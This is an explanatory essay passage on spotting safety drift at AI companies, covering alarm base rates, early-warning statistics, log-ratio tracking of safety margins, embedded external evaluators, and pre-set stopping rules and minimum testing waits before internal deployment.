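Suppose drift is present in 5 percent of quarters, and an indicator raises an alarm in 80 percent of the quarters with drift and 10 percent of those without it. Out of 1,000 quarters, 50 have drift, and the indicator raises an alarm in 40 of them. It also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950. So 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, occur in quarters with drift.

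The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of drift from 5 percent to 30 percent. At these rates, acting on every alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of catching real drift is more than about 3.4 times the burden of each response. An investigation of a few days would easily meet that threshold, but a month without releases might not.

Using seven indicators makes false alarms more common if any one can raise the alarm. If each has a 10 percent false alarm rate and they are independent, at least one will sound in 52 percent of quarters without drift. Requiring at least three to sound in the same quarter cuts this to under 3 percent. But the invented company's indicators are not independent, so its false alarm rate under the three-indicator rule would be higher.

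A second check helps more if it relies on different evidence, such as an audit of closed findings. If the audit has the same error rates as the indicator and the two make mistakes independently, drift is present in 77 percent of the cases where both signal it. However, requiring both to signal drift catches only 64 percent of real drift.

Nobody knows how often drift is present at AI companies. If it were present in 30 percent of quarters instead of 5 percent, a single alarm would be right 77 percent of the time. Someone who already suspects that companies are drifting should therefore take the same alarm more seriously than someone who doesn't.

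### Slower recovery before a collapse

The seven indicators require people to choose what to count and how much change is too much. Ecologists have looked for warning signs that require less knowledge of the system. Near a tipping point, many systems take longer to recover from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down.

Suppose random events typically push a safety backlog up or down by 10 findings a month. If the team corrects half of any deviation by the following month, the backlog typically strays about 12 findings from its normal level. If the team can correct only a tenth, the backlog strays about 23. The correlation between one month's backlog and the next month's also rises, from 0.5 to 0.9. An analyst who sees the swings growing (rising variance) and each month looking more like the last (rising autocorrelation) may suspect that the team is losing its ability to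 recover, even without knowing where the tipping point is.

The method's error rates are discouraging. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, examined a simulated population, an experiment in which researchers pushed water fleas towards a crash, and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. They fitted two models to each, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, and simulated both 500 times to measure how well rising variance distinguished the two.

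| Data | Observations | Crashes caught with 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 81% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

For the water fleas, an alarm was equally likely in a stable system and in one about to crash, so alarms did not help predict crashes. A company that recorded its backlog monthly would need 16 months to collect that many observations. Fitting the two models directly to the data worked better, catching 34 percent of the water flea crashes at the same false alarm rate. But the analyst must assume the right kind of tipping point, and Boettiger and Hastings describe their comparison as a best case for both methods.

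*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) identifies a problem with testing early-warning signals on past disasters. In its simulations, conditions never deteriorated, but the population still collapsed by chance in 266 runs. Many of these runs showed rising variance and autocorrelation just before the collapse. A population can collapse by chance only through a quick series of steps in the same direction, which looks like slower recovery in the data.

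The hindsight problem with drift has a statistical version. A researcher who selects companies that had accidents and checks whether their numbers became erratic beforehand will often find that they did, even if chance caused the accidents.

*Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows that the signal can also be absent in fairly simple ecological models that do collapse. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signal and never collapse. The method is especially poorly suited to an AI company because it needs conditions that change slowly, and a new model every few weeks can change how fast findings arrive. An analyst could still plot the variance of the backlog, but shouldn't treat a rise alone as an alarm.

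### Drift in shares of a whole

Another approach tracks how an organization or a piece of software divides its effort. Suppose a safety team spends 20 percent of its time improving its tools, then 10 percent, then 5. The team has halved the share each time, as the capability trap would predict, but in percentage points the decline slows from ten to five. Statisticians therefore often compare the logarithms of ratios between shares, so that both halvings count as equal steps.

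Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, uses this idea to turn part of Rasmussen's diagram into measurements. The method records how far the shares have moved from a reference point, which way they moved most recently, and how far they are from each declared limit. It also separates a change in the work from a change in the limit:

change in margin = change in limit − change in share

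Tracking a safety limit and actual performance separately could reveal when a looser limit is masking a decline. Suppose a company allows at most 10 percent of open findings to be more than 90 days old, and the actual share is 8 percent. A year later, the limit is 20 percent and the share is 15 percent. A compliance report would show an improvement, because the margin has grown from two percentage points to five. But the limit rose by ten points, and the share of findings more than 90 days old rose by seven.

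Krasnovsky has tested the method on software. In each of 250 pairs of runs, computing power gradually shifted between 11 components in one run but not in the other. A detector based on plain shares and one based on log ratios both detected every shift, but the log-ratio detector was faster in 207 pairs and slower in three. On average it was 50 seconds earlier, or 39 seconds with a stricter threshold that gave both detectors the same number of false alarms.

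These early results are about detecting a change, which is easier than predicting a failure. Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing the declared limits leads to failures, or that acting on the warnings prevents any. The method also leaves out organizational pressure, the part of Rasmussen's model that explains why drift happens. A safety team could use the equation for margins, which needs only a spreadsheet, and wait for evidence about the rest.

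### Who reads the indicators

An early-warning indicator needs someone who is required to respond to it. According to Leveson, an audit two years before the Bhopal disaster noted most of the practices that led to it. Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected them.

At an AI company, the head of the safety team could check the backlog and alert times every week, since she can move staff in response. Exceptions, late discoveries and accepted repeats should go to the board as well, because managers who grant exceptions are poor judges of whether they grant too many. The company also needs people whose careers don't depend on it to read these indicators.

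Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees, may fill that role. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given such access to six people from METR, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

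OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

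The scope of an assessment matters for detecting drift because the evidence is usually spread across several teams. An assessor who studies only a model's behaviour might never see the exception log, and one who studies only the monitoring might not know how old the open findings are. Delays also matter, because if a company releases a model every six weeks, it will have released another by the time a warning comes out two months late.

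Before Apollo signed with OpenAI, it argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is correct. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims. For example, a company might claim that its monitors cover every training run, and an evaluator with access to the records could check this.

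*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's version will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that both companies granted access voluntarily. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators at every frontier AI company, which would make it harder for a company to withdraw access after a bad report.

### A stopping rule fixed in advance

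People are reluctant to believe an indicator that conflicts with a pressing goal. Leveson lists this among the biases that an indicator programme has to control. It is a good reason to decide how to respond to a warning before anyone knows which release the response will delay.

Since an alarm may be right only 30 percent of the time, the rule should probably have two steps. For example, if three of the seven indicators worsen by more than a set amount in one quarter, an outside auditor investigates and reports within 14 days. If the auditor confirms that the safety margin is shrinking, the company releases no new model until it has fewer than 50 open findings. A waiver requires the board's approval, and the company publishes the reason for it.

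The invented company would have 71 open findings at the end of the second quarter. It resolves just under six a week. If two new ones a week still came in during the pause, it would need five to six weeks to get below the limit. The team would be tempted to shorten the pause by closing findings carelessly, so the auditor should re-test a sample of the closed findings.

Pauses have their own risks. In QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), two Netflix staff describe how stopping all software changes after a failure leaves bugs and security holes unrepaired, and how a backlog of changes reaches users all at once when the freeze ends. These risks are a strong objection to a rule that stops everything, but a much weaker one to a rule that exempts repairs and brings new models back one at a time.

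### A minimum wait before internal use

A minimum testing period applies every time, so unlike a stopping rule, it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a warning.

The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most systemic risks before public release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks, or about 20 business days, before its release in August 2025. But a company may already be using a model internally when this testing begins.

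annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed in November to start the clock earlier. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model during or after training. Under the proposal, the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the checkpoint exactly. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply only to model families substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint to deal with one specific incident.

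Training could continue during the wait. Pausing it, annawang argues, would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is narrower in one respect, because it would stop a company only from using the new model to improve future ones.

How much a wait improves safety depends on how long problems take to find. If testers take 60 days on average to find a worrying ability, as in the earlier estimate based on GPT-4, their chance of finding it during the wait is as follows.

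| Wait | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 15% |
| 14 days | 21% |
| 28 days | 37% |
| 60 days | 63% |
| 90 days | 78% |

Anthropic's current 14-day wait would therefore miss most problems of this kind, though it could catch those that show up within days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that 14 days is far too short to slow a dangerous race. Even over six generations of models, a number he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days.

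A longer wait would also slow AI progress less than one might expect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays aren't longer because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from the same forecasting model as Lifland's, so they don't independently confirm his. As with the six-week training delay, the time could still be useful for safety work.

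The wait would slow the company's own research, but not that of a rival in a country without the rule. It would also be wasted if nobody had time to test. Anthropic's new top models came out about 70 days apart in 2026, so one 60-day wait would usually end before the next began. At 90 days the waits would often overlap, and the same testers would have to divide their time between two models. The law would need to require a minimum amount of testing as well as a minimum wait.

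Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, suggests a simpler rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. This would stop a company from speeding up its own work with its best models while keeping them from the public, which is also the concern in *Beware delaying public deployment*. But it would also give the company a strong reason to release each model sooner, so the rule would need to include a minimum testing period before public release.
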